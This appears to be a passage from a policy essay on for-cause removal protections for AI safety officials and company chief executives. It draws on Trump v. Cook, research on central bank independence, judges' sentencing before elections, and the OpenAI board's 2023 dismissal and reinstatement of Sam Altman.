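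Officers in other removal disputes have not always stayed in office while the dispute continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Supreme Court in 2025 suspended orders that had kept members of two federal boards in office, partly to avoid the disruption of repeated removals and reinstatements. The Court left in place an order that let the head of the US Copyright Office continue to serve. A drafter who wants the holder of an AI safety post to stay during a dispute should therefore write that into the rule.

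### The dissents and the open questions

Thomas would have ruled for the President on almost every point. He argued that "cause" requires only a reason connected with the officer's fitness, and that apparent mortgage fraud by a financial regulator easily qualifies. Other statutes of the period expressly required notice and a hearing, and this one didn't. Thomas also thought that courts had no power to reinstate Cook and that the for-cause clause was unconstitutional. The majority replied that the rule on notice was already known when Congress legislated, so Congress had no need to repeat it. That answer is persuasive for a federal statute passed soon after the Court announced the rule. It would be less persuasive for a company charter, whose drafters may never have heard of the rule, so a charter should set out the procedure in full.

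Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the Court should have issued a short order the previous autumn and left the novel questions to the lower courts. He would have sided with the President on both grounds the district court had given. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also objected to the breadth of the ruling, and she noted a practical problem in that the district court's order, read literally, barred removing Cook over the mortgage allegations no matter how much process she received. The majority read the order as blocking only the August 2025 letter, so the President could try again.

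The Court didn't decide whether the mortgage allegations would amount to cause if true, how much courts should defer to a President's findings, or whether the Constitution would require a hearing if the statute didn't.

Trump tried again in August 2026. The White House told Cook that he was considering removing her, and she answered in writing, as Volkova reported in *Cook denies 'intentional wrongdoing' as Trump seeks ouster* (2026). On 7 October Trump created a three-member committee to hear the allegations and recommend whether there was cause. The Dispute Index lists its members as Kevin Hassett, who advises Trump on economic policy, and the heads of two federal agencies, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Office of Government Ethics. The hearing was to be closed and last no more than four hours. Cook's lawyer objected that Hassett had already said the President had cause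 to fire her. In a letter of 16 November, the lawyer said Cook would not attend unless the White House changed the panel's membership and gave her time to study the evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). By then the hearing had been moved to 14 December.

No later ruling has settled what cause means. On 6 November Cook and the Justice Department jointly asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). Cook has had more notice and opportunity to respond than she had in 2025, but the President chose the people who will hear her answer.

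### Two members of an AI oversight board

The charge against Cook had nothing to do with how she did her job, but disputes over AI safety officials will more often be about their decisions. For example, a public board might have members who each decide on particular models. The law would allow their removal only for cause and require them to read an outside evaluation before approving a release.

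Member A reads the evaluation of a model, thinks the model is too dangerous and halts it. The developer releases it in another country, where it causes no harm in its first year. Member B approves a different model, which later helps criminals shut down a hospital network. In one version, B never opened the evaluation. In another, B read it, noted its warning about cyberattacks and concluded in writing that the developer's safeguards were good enough.

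| Test | A halted a model that proved harmless | B approved without the evaluation | B read the evaluation and weighed it differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, as Manners and Menand read them | No cause | Neglect of duty | No cause unless the reasoning was inept |
| The government's definition in *Trump v. Cook* | Cause, if the remover doubts A's competence | Cause | Cause, if the remover doubts B's competence |
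| The Supreme Court's substantial threshold | Probably no cause | Probably cause | Probably no cause |
| Outcome alone | Cause | Cause, but only because of the incident | Cause |

The entries for the Supreme Court's threshold are predictions, since the Court has never applied it to a decision made in office. All three decisions are closely connected with the member's duties, so the connection requirement doesn't separate them, and the outcomes depend mostly on seriousness and pretext. Skipping a required evaluation of a powerful model is serious, and it bears on B's fitness for the post whatever the remover's motives. Removing A after a halt that cost a developer a lot of money looks much more like an attempt to find a more agreeable replacement.

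Under the government's definition, the remover could say that the halt had raised concerns about A's ability to assess models, without having to say that A was too strict. A harmless year abroad would make that sound reasonable, though it is very weak evidence. Suppose A put the chance of a disaster in the first year at 5%, and a critic put it at 0.1%. If the two estimates were equally credible beforehand, a year without a disaster lowers the probability that A's was right from 50% to about 49%. The model might also be used differently abroad than at home.

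The incident is somewhat better evidence against B, but even careful officials will sometimes approve a model that causes harm, unless they refuse every model with any risk. If B read the evaluation and explained the decision, the incident is a good reason to re-examine the explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation was incompetent when B wrote it.

If B skipped the evaluation, that was neglect whether or not anyone later attacked the hospitals. A rule that removes members only after incidents would miss most such cases. If a hundred members each skipped the evaluation of a model with a 2% chance of causing an incident, about 98 would keep their jobs. Under a process test, members could be removed for failing to do the required work or to give reasons that a competent person could give. This would cover every member whose omission was discovered, and an inspector could discover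 it before any harm occurred.

Notice and a hearing are useful even when the charge looks clear. B might answer that the law exempted that type of model, or that the developer sent the evaluation only after the vote. The remover can check either answer against documents within days. A hearing would be much less conclusive for A, whose defence is an argument about probabilities.

### Can a process test protect bad judgment?

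A critic of the process test would say that a board most needs to remove the member who reads everything and still gets it wrong. Under this test, B could repeatedly approve dangerous models, attach ten pages of reasons each time and never give cause for removal. The test might also encourage members to spend their time on paperwork that protects them from removal. The objection is partly right, because a process test will protect some people with poor judgment, and waiting for a long record of mistakes could be very dangerous in a field where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

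A demanding process test can still catch much bad judgment. It can require reasons that address the strongest contrary evidence, so ten pages of reasons that ignored the evaluation's main warning would fail. It can also require predictions that others can check soon. Suppose B must state, for each release, the chance that outside testers will defeat the model's safeguards within a month. B says 10% for each of fifty releases, and the testers succeed on fifteen. If the releases were independent and B's estimates were accurate, the chance of fifteen or more successes would be less than one in ten thousand. The board could then charge B with ineptitude based on that record, without deciding who was right about any single model.

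The independence assumption is generous, since one new technique may defeat the safeguards of many models at once. Checkable predictions also cover only the more frequent failures. A member could predict ordinary misuse well but be badly wrong about a system escaping human control, and no record of reasonable length would show it. Removal for cause is a poor remedy for that kind of error. Letting colleagues overrule the member works faster and doesn't require anyone to prove incompetence. When doubts about a member fall short of incompetence, a fixed term at least limits how long the member stays on the board.

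The process test therefore suits boards whose other members can correct a bad decision. If one person can approve a release alone, there is a stronger case both for allowing removal for poor judgment and for not giving one person that power.

### Who decides whether cause exists

The remover can decide fastest whether there is cause. Trump dismissed Cook five days after the public accusation. An AI company's chief executive could dismiss a member in an afternoon, and that speed is valuable if the member is approving evaluations without reading them. But if the remover's decision is final, the remover can call a policy disagreement incompetence and nobody can correct it. The majority in *Trump v. Cook* thought that protection without notice or court review would amount to little more than at-will employment.

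A court is more independent but slower. By Alito's count, the district court took 12 days to issue its temporary order, and the Supreme Court then kept the case for more than 280 days. Fifteen months after the dismissal letter, no court had finally decided whether there was cause. Some of that delay was avoidable. Alito blamed the Supreme Court for a nine-month standstill in the lower courts, and thought the district court might otherwise have decided the case by June 2026. Even a few months is a long time in this industry, where Anthropic's chief executive regarded a six-week postponement of one model as very substantial. Judges are well equipped to find out whether B opened the evaluation, but they would find it harder to say whether a competent specialist could hold B's view of the safeguards. Deferential review might lead them to accept the remover's opinion on that point.

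A panel of specialists could judge B's reasoning better, but members who share A's fears about AI would tend to clear A and condemn B, and members who don't would tend to do the reverse. Trump's committee shows the danger of letting the remover choose the members, and it isn't a panel of mortgage specialists either. Much earlier, President Taft also convened a formal committee of inquiry before deciding whether he had cause to dismiss two members of the Board of General Appraisers, a customs board.

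A better panel would have members whom neither the remover nor the accused could choose alone. It would decide whether any competent person could have made this decision on this evidence, rather than who was right. Specialists who would have voted differently from B might still agree that B's view was reasonable. Requiring four of five panellists to find incompetence would protect a minority view on AI risk that at least two of them considered reasonable.

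Panels take weeks or months. Trump's memorandum allowed 29 days between the creation of the committee and its hearing, and the later hearing date extended that to 68. A standing panel with a deadline in the rules could probably finish within a month. A court challenge might follow, but the judge would start with a record and a specialist finding.

The harm from any delay depends on what the official can do in the meantime. If A stays in office during the dispute, more releases will probably be postponed. If the B who skips evaluations stays, there could be another attack on a hospital. The rule could let both keep their posts but allow a majority of the other members to lift A's halts, and require a colleague's signature on B's approvals until the panel reports.

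## Evidence from central banks, regulators and courts

Rules about panels, hearings and staying in post are worthwhile only if legal protection changes what officials do. Economists have tested this most thoroughly with central banks. Countries have very different rules on who may dismiss the governor, and statistical offices usually publish inflation figures monthly, so researchers can check whether the rules are associated with high inflation, which nearly everyone wants to avoid.

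The reason for protecting central bankers also resembles the reason for protecting safety officers. A government facing an election can gain from low interest rates because they stimulate the economy before most of the inflation arrives. An AI company can likewise earn revenue from a release long before any harm appears.

### Dismissal rules and inflation

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 features, including the rule for dismissing the governor. On that feature, a law scored 0 if the government could dismiss the governor unconditionally, 0.83 if it allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 1 if it did not mention dismissal. The top score is questionable, because a law that does not mention dismissal may protect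 a governor less than a for-cause clause does, as it would in the United States.

Among the 21 industrial countries, those whose laws gave the central bank more independence had lower inflation. The gap in legal independence between the lowest scorers of the 1980s (Norway and Belgium) and the highest (West Germany) was associated with a difference in inflation of about three percentage points. Among developing countries, legal independence made no detectable difference to inflation.

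Even the result for industrial countries is weak evidence about dismissal, because the dismissal rule makes up only 5% of the index. When Cukierman and colleagues separated the parts, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made no significant contribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that the Federal Reserve already can't directly finance the US government, so the most influential part of such an index is of little use to Congress. In AI, the equivalent of a lending limit would be a rule about releases, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails a specified test. Such a rule might do more than one about who may dismiss the safety officer.

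These figures don't prove that dismissal rules have no effect. The separate test for industrial countries had only 60 observations, and it combined the dismissal rule with three other rules about governors. Later studies with larger samples have found more evidence that the law has an effect, including in developing countries.

Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies in a meta-regression, which looks for patterns across published results. They found significant publication bias, meaning that studies reporting an effect were more likely to be published, but independence still had a genuine effect on inflation after they allowed for this bias. Another version of *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* adds that the result for rich countries depends on the measure of independence and the period. But pooling studies can't correct a flaw they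 share. As the Congressional Research Service points out, countries that already want a stable economy may be more likely to create independent central banks. Those countries might have had low inflation under either kind of removal rule.

### How often governors leave

Cukierman and colleagues doubted that the law showed how independent a central bank was in practice, so they also counted how often each country changed its governor. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed. Argentine governors lasted about a year on average. Across all the countries, the legal term explained very little of the difference in turnover.

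Developing countries that changed central bank governors frequently had much higher inflation. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that a country with 11% inflation and a new governor every five years would have about 23% inflation if it changed governors every two years. Industrial countries showed no such pattern. Iceland, for example, had the fewest changes in that group, one in 29 years, and the highest inflation. A long tenure doesn't necessarily indicate independence, because a governor who always does what the government wants can stay for decades.

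The link between governor turnover and inflation in developing countries could also arise because governors lose their jobs when inflation is high. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, tested this with data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. Governments were more likely to replace a governor when inflation was high, around elections and during political instability. After they accounted for inflation's effect on turnover, turnover no longer explained differences in inflation between countries.

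Cukierman and colleagues had considered the same problem and reached the opposite conclusion. Their correction relied partly on each country's inflation in the previous decade, and it works only if past inflation affects present inflation solely through the turnover of governors. That is hard to believe, because another calculation in their article shows that past inflation strongly predicts present inflation even when past turnover is held constant. The original pattern is also fragile. Sturm and de Haan (2001), in *Inflation in Developing Countries*, found that turnover often had no significant effect once they controlled for other differences between countries, and that any significant effect appeared only when they included countries with very high inflation.

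A count of departures also mixes two kinds of removal. A government might replace a governor after inflation has got out of control, which may be how supporters of accountability want the power used. It might also replace one for refusing to cut interest rates before an election, which is what protection is meant to prevent.

Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, used data from 1972 to 2006 to record whether each governor left early and whether the successor came from the government. Early departures and government successors were associated with higher inflation, while routine replacements at the end of a term were not. This is a better measure of political removal than turnover, but motives still have to be inferred. A governor may leave early because of illness or failure, and a successor from the government may be independent.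 Political upheaval could also cause both the early departure and the inflation. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010), in *When is a central bank governor replaced?*, found that political and regime instability helps to predict which governors leave before their terms end.

### What happens after a political replacement

The best recent evidence comes from *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026), which covers 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. The economists used news reports from the time to classify 50 of the changes as politically motivated, either because the government had forced the old governor out or because it chose the new one for political reasons. They then compared what followed with events in countries that kept their governor at the time.

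After a political change of governor, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose, although the estimates for inflation are imprecise. Economic growth also rose for a while, so governments got some of what they wanted. Forecasters' expectations of inflation five years ahead rose by about one percentage point relative to similar countries when the new governor held unorthodox views on monetary policy, but barely moved when the new governor was orthodox. This suggests that much of the long-term damage comes from the choice of successor rather than from the removal itself.

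The study can't isolate the effect of dismissal because it groups governors whom the government forced out with those who retired on schedule and were succeeded by a loyalist. It also excludes departures that all three economists attributed to a personal scandal. That makes sense if the scandal is real, but a government might use a scandal as a pretext, as Lisa Cook says President Trump did with her mortgages. Only five of the 50 political changes took place in advanced economies, so the findings apply mainly to emerging markets.

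Bolhuis and colleagues found almost no relationship between a central bank's legal independence and the share of its governors who were replaced for political reasons. Governments with strict laws seem to have found other ways to get the governor they wanted.

One such way is to appoint a loyal governor in the first place. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examines 317 appointments in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. It rates each new governor's independence using the person's ties to the government, press reports at the time, and a survey of economists in each country, answered by 262 of the 587 contacted. If legal reform worked as intended, it should have led to more independent appointees.

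Reforms of appointment, term and dismissal rules had no visible relationship with how independent new governors were. Where central banks had gained the power to set monetary policy, stronger protection for governors was associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues call this a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of control will look for another if the politics haven't changed. Outside constraints, such as an application to join the European Union or a loan from the International Monetary Fund, seemed to weaken the effect.

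A typical increase in a central bank governor's independence (one standard deviation) was associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a chance of a sovereign debt crisis 4.1 points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that the appointments may not have caused these differences, since governments may be more inclined to appoint allies when inflation and debt are already a problem. The independence scores also rely partly on experts' memories of appointments made up to 35 years earlier, and later events may have influenced those memories.

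The seesaw effect is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect AI safety officers. A chief executive who can't dismiss the officer has more reason to appoint an agreeable one, and the for-cause clause will then protect that officer from a later board that wants someone tougher. Protection from removal therefore needs a separate check on appointment, such as having independent directors choose the officer.

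### Pressure without dismissal

Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, had the same for-cause protection as a governor that Lisa Cook has. President Nixon, an old friend who had appointed him, joked at the swearing-in that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that "my views are the ones that should be followed". Nixon's secret recordings and Burns's diary both confirm that Nixon repeatedly pressed him to ease monetary policy before the 1972 election.

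*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses this episode to estimate how political pressure affects the economy. Drechsel found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Federal Reserve officials in presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Most contacts are probably innocent, since a president may just want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore built a statistical model that assumes pressure was the main cause of the surge in contacts in late 1971, and used it to look for similar pressure in other years.

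In the model, pressure equal to ten extra contacts in a quarter initially cuts interest rates by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years. Six months of pressure at half Nixon's level raises prices by about 7% over the following decade. Drechsel found little sign that output or employment rose, but Bolhuis and colleagues found that growth rose temporarily after political changes of governor. The two studies cover different countries and different kinds of interference, so both may be right.

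The model partly assumes its conclusion. It defines political pressure as something that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, so it can test only the size and duration of the price effect, not its initial direction. The interpretation of 1971 is also open to dispute. Drechsel concedes that the diary contains no "smoking gun", and cites Robert Hetzel's historical account, in which Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power and so had his own reasons for easy money. In support of the political-pressure interpretation, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Federal Reserve's policy committee between Burns's appointment and the election were for tighter policy, while most dissenters after the election wanted easier policy. A second version of the model, which adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s, produced similar results.

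If Drechsel's reading is right, Nixon could still influence Burns through friendship, private meetings and angry letters, even though a clause prevented him from removing Burns. An AI company's safety officer is likely to see the chief executive far more often than Burns saw Nixon. Publishing records of such contacts might help a little. A drafter could also require the chief executive to put any objection to a safety decision in writing.

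### Regulators

Regulators have no standard measure of performance comparable to inflation for central banks, so most researchers study whether regulators are independent rather than whether they decide well. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop compared regulatory agencies in many countries and found that those with more formal independence tended to have more actual independence. This is more encouraging than the evidence on central bank appointments. But researchers have to infer actual independence from signs such as how often an agency's leaders change, which creates the same problem as counting changes of central bank governor.

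Appointments can also undo removal protection at American commissions. Neal Devins and David Lewis argued in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008) that as the two parties moved further apart, presidents chose more committed partisans as commissioners. A president whose party holds most of the seats on a commission can then expect its support without threatening to remove anyone. Staggered terms and limits on how many members may come from one party delay this until the president has filled enough seats. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because commissioners who vote as the president would like may sincerely agree.

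Trump's dismissals of commissioners in 2025 made the threat of removal much more credible for the remaining members of several bodies, and may eventually provide a better test of how that threat affects decisions. But the dismissals also changed who was voting. After two Democrats lost their seats on the Federal Trade Commission, only Republicans remained, so a change in the commission's decisions could reflect its new membership just as well as fear of removal. A convincing study would compare how the members who stayed voted in similar cases before and after the dismissals. It would also have to separate the effect of the threat from the effects of other changes in the law and in the president's instructions.

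### Judges before elections

Courts provide cleaner evidence of how the threat of losing a job affects decisions. Trial judges in Pennsylvania must periodically win a vote to stay in office. The date is set years in advance, so it doesn't depend on the cases before them. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) examined 22,095 criminal sentences from the 1990s and found that judges imposed longer ones as their elections approached. It attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, an average of roughly 30 to 45 days per case.

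Huber and Gordon argue that voters know little about most cases and are more likely to hear about overly lenient sentences than overly harsh ones. A judge worried about the next election therefore has a reason to err on the side of harshness. Voters rarely remove judges in such elections, so even a fairly small risk of removal seems to be enough to affect sentencing, as the models of pandering predict.

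This is strong evidence that accountability changes decisions, at least in one state and for serious crimes. It is harder to say whether accountability makes them worse. The timing of an election has nothing to do with what a defendant deserves, so two people who committed the same crime should not get different sentences because of it. That inconsistency is a fault even if nobody can say which sentence was right. Still, someone who thinks the usual sentences were too lenient could argue that the election brought judges closer to what the public wanted.

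The same method could work for AI safety officers on renewable contracts. Outside experts could grade the evidence for each release without knowing the officer's decision or its date. If the officer approved models on weaker evidence as renewal approached, the contract would be affecting decisions. An approaching renewal would probably make an AI officer more lenient, since the chief executive notices a delayed release immediately. It could make a public regulator harsher, as happened with the judges.

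### Ways round a removal rule

In many cases, governments have got what they wanted from central banks without formally dismissing anyone. Some let a governor's term run out. For two decades every governor of the Reserve Bank of India had received a two-year extension after an initial three years, but Raghuram Rajan left in 2016 after three, following weeks of public attacks. A single long term without renewal would have prevented the government from using the three-year mark to replace him, but such terms also keep poor governors in office for longer.

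Part of the current dispute over the Federal Reserve is similar. Trump repeatedly demanded lower interest rates from its chair, Jerome Powell, and then nominated Kevin Warsh to succeed him, according to Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington. Choosing a successor is legal and is an ordinary way for elected governments to influence central banks.

Pressuring an official to resign can be faster than formally removing them. Yakiv Smolii, the governor of Ukraine's central bank, resigned in 2020 and complained of political pressure. In Greece, prosecutors charged the wife of the central bank governor, Yannis Stournaras, and many observers saw the case as a way to make him resign. A court found her not guilty, but only after many years, according to Ioannidou and colleagues. An officer who resigns usually cannot challenge the departure as a wrongful removal, and a confidentiality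 agreement may prevent them from explaining why they left. A company's rules could treat a resignation under documented pressure as a dismissal and let the officer report privately to the board.

A leader's departure can also lead other staff to leave. GlobalCapital's *EM leaders bullying central bank governors are harming their countries* reported that after Smolii resigned, the deputy governor of Ukraine's central bank and other reform-minded employees left too. One economist said the resignation had "killed the organisation". In an AI company, the loss of staff can come first. If executives move the engineers who run dangerous-capability tests to other projects, the safety officer keeps the title and the veto but has no evidence to justify using it.

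Budget cuts damage independence just as removal at will does. When Cukierman and colleagues surveyed specialists on central banks' independence in practice, they asked who set each bank's budget and its senior officials' salaries. A central bank can often pay its costs from its own income, but an AI oversight body might depend on an annual grant. If it halted a popular model, the government could cut the grant without giving any reason that a court would review, and the body might be unable to pay for independent testing the next year.

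Unfilled seats can stop a body from acting. When Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had two members left, one too few to decide cases. Leaving the seat empty after an ordinary resignation would have had the same effect. A law can reduce this risk by letting members serve until their successors arrive or by lowering the quorum when seats are vacant. But a member who stays on after their term ends may serve only until the government chooses to appoint someone else.

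A drafter can close some of these routes, but doing so has drawbacks. For example, a guaranteed budget could not be cut even if the official in charge wasted it.

### Why comparisons of laws can mislead

All these routes make it hard to learn about the effects of protection by comparing legal texts. Suppose officials who are protected from removal for their decisions make a serious error in 10% of important decisions, and unprotected officials do so in 30%. Half of the countries with a for-cause law evade it, and a quarter of the countries without one protect their officials anyway, through custom. A researcher who compared the laws would find an error rate of 20% in countries with a for-cause law and 25% in countries without one. That difference is five percentage points, although real protection cuts errors by 20.

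The smaller number is a reasonable forecast for a country that copies the dismissal clause and changes nothing else. A country that also has rules for appointments, budgets and renewals could expect a larger effect. The weak results for dismissal rules are therefore good evidence that a clause does little on its own, but they don't establish that protected officials would behave no differently.

Comparisons can also exaggerate the benefit of for-cause protection. If countries with honest politics are more likely to pass for-cause laws, their officials will do better for reasons unrelated to those laws. Comparisons of AI companies would have the same problem, because a company that gave its safety officer strong protection in 2026 would probably differ from its competitors in many other ways, including how much its chief executive worried about risk.

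### How far the findings apply to AI safety

The biggest difference is that a removal rule's effect on AI disasters would be much harder to measure. In the earlier example, a careful official has a 1% yearly chance of disaster and a careless one has a 3% chance. Suppose that one removal rule always produced careful officials and another always produced careless ones. A researcher would need about 770 years of experience under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Bolhuis and colleagues' data cover 28 economies over 25 years, or about 700 years in total. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so counting AI disasters will not settle the question.

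Inflation is also a one-sided measure of a central banker's decisions. A governor who kept interest rates far too high would cause a lot of needless unemployment, but would look successful in a study that measured only inflation, because inflation would be low. Similarly, a safety officer who halted every release would have a perfect record on accidents. Any evaluation of protected officers would therefore need to measure the benefits lost through caution, for example by tracking how often outside experts thought a halt was unjustified.

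The central bank evidence is more useful for showing the direction of pressure, because a government before an election and a chief executive with a launch date both have reason to prefer the immediate gain. But a central bank has allies in bondholders, who are hurt by inflation, and a safety officer may have no similar allies. Ioannidou and colleagues found that bond prices rose slightly when governments announced more independent governors. A typical difference in independence came with an extra return of 0.12% over 11 days. A government that appoints a loyalist can therefore expect to pay a little more to borrow. An AI company's shareholders, by contrast, may profit from a release whose risks fall on other people, so the company's share price could rise when it replaces a strict safety officer with a lenient one.

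Central bankers also agree more closely about their goal. Most accept that inflation should be low and stable, and many have a numerical target, so a protected governor has discretion over how to reach the goal but little over the goal itself. Protected AI officials would often have to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as estimate how large the risk is. The evidence from central banks gives much stronger support for independence in estimating risk than in deciding how much to accept.

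## Removing the chief executive of an AI company

The chief executive usually makes the final decision about how much risk an AI company accepts, and corporate law gives chief executives almost no job security. OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Delaware's statute leaves officers' terms to a company's bylaws or its board, and standard bylaws let the board remove any officer at will, meaning at any time and with or without cause.

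Shareholders who want a new chief executive normally have to persuade the existing directors or elect different ones. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that would have let shareholders dismiss officers directly, because managing the company is the board's job.

A contract can make a dismissal expensive, but it rarely prevents one. Courts are very reluctant to force a company to keep a leader its board no longer trusts, so a chief executive who wins a wrongful-dismissal case usually gets money rather than the job back. Lisa Cook, by contrast, remained a Federal Reserve governor while she challenged her removal in court.

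### Cause and severance in executive contracts

In *An Empirical Analysis of CEO Employment Contracts* (2006), Thomas and Schwab examined the wording of 375 contracts between large American public companies and their chief executives. Such contracts usually define cause narrowly, typically as wilful misconduct, serious crime, failure to perform the job's duties or breach of the duty of loyalty. If the board dismisses a chief executive for any other reason, the company owes severance, commonly two or three years' salary and often a bonus. Many contracts promise the same to a chief executive who resigns for "good reason", for example because the board has cut their authority.

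Under such a contract, the board would probably have cause to dismiss a chief executive who hid a dangerous test result from it. It probably would not have cause to dismiss one who misjudged the result and released the model, or one who delayed a harmless model for six months. The board could still dismiss either of these two, but it would have to pay them severance.

Severance is a trivial expense for a large AI company. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and a severance payment of $50 million would be about 0.006% of that. A board would not keep a chief executive it thought reckless, or far too timid, to save that amount.

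Severance could still affect the chief executive's own decisions. In the earlier example, an official who was 70% confident that halting a release was right would back down if halting it raised the chance of dismissal by more than 10 percentage points. If severance makes up for half the loss of the job, that threshold rises to 20 points. But the board can still appoint someone who will release the model, so severance matters little to a chief executive who cares mainly about whether the model is released.

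### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Microsoft and other investors had put billions of dollars into its commercial subsidiary, but they elected no directors, and the board's duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors' returns. Three of the board's six members worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason.

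Toner testified in 2026 that a starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever confiding some of his concerns to her, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk, nobody has more to*. Sutskever told the same court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* gives a milder account, in which he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, but in both accounts his doubts began well before the board acted.

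On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him and was about to announce it. This account comes from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about the company. In its public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

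Over the weekend the directors discussed bringing Altman back, then replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take up that offer, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Harvard Law*. The letter demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. Many of the signatories had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price valuing the company at about $86 billion.

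Murati was the first to sign the letter, according to 中国企业家杂志, and Sutskever signed it too. Murati had also stayed in touch with Altman. Fortune (2026) quotes a text exchange from the trial in which he asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad".

Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, Sutskever and McCauley left the board. McCauley had served since 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

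### The outside review and the 2026 trial

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the episode. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted hurriedly, without making a full inquiry, warning the people most affected or letting Altman answer their concerns. OpenAI published only the summary, and the directors who received the review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so the review is useful evidence but not entirely independent.

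More evidence came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Murati testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). Former directors and executives also said Altman resisted the board's oversight. Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal.

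Part of Murati's testimony suggests that candour and safety are harder to separate than the review implies. She said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She also testified that she did not think he was telling the truth at the time. Directors don't test models themselves, so if executives mislead one another about safety reviews, the board can't oversee safety, even if its members see the problem as one of honesty.

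The trial didn't establish who was right. Murati and Sutskever had both left to start their own AI companies, and Musk owned a competitor, so several of Altman's critics had reasons to want OpenAI weakened. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit purpose, not that the board had been right to dismiss Altman. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found against Musk, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims.

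### The board's legal power and everyone else's leverage

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman without cause, and they used it while giving almost no reason. No court overturned their decision. They reversed it themselves because nearly everyone who made the company valuable was about to leave. Altman's contract played no part in the reversal, since he drew a small salary and held no direct stake in the company.

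No removal standard could have taken away the staff's leverage. Even a company that gives its investors no vote on the chief executive can't stop its engineers from resigning or its largest investor from hiring them. The employees' threat to resign was unusually strong because Microsoft could give them jobs and the computing power they needed to continue their work.

The case is therefore better evidence about preparation than about the choice between at-will and for-cause removal. Suppose a board values the company at 100 under a leader it trusts and at 70 under its current leader, whom it doesn't trust. If it dismisses the leader and the staff revolt, the leader returns and the directors lose their seats, an outcome they value at 50. Dismissal is then worth trying only if the chance that the staff will accept it is above 40%. OpenAI's directors could probably have raised that chance substantially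 by choosing a successor who supported the decision, guaranteeing the employees' share sale and publishing specific reasons. According to the review, they hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

A for-cause rule might have helped the directors. It would have made them write down charges, collect documents and hear Altman's answer. If the charge of deceiving the board had held up, it would probably have counted as cause under an ordinary executive contract. Staff who had seen an outside lawyer's findings might have been slower to sign the letter. But notice would have given Altman weeks to organise support. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors kept the plan secret because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. A compromise would be to suspend a chief executive on full pay during a short inquiry, although loyal staff might revolt over that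 too.

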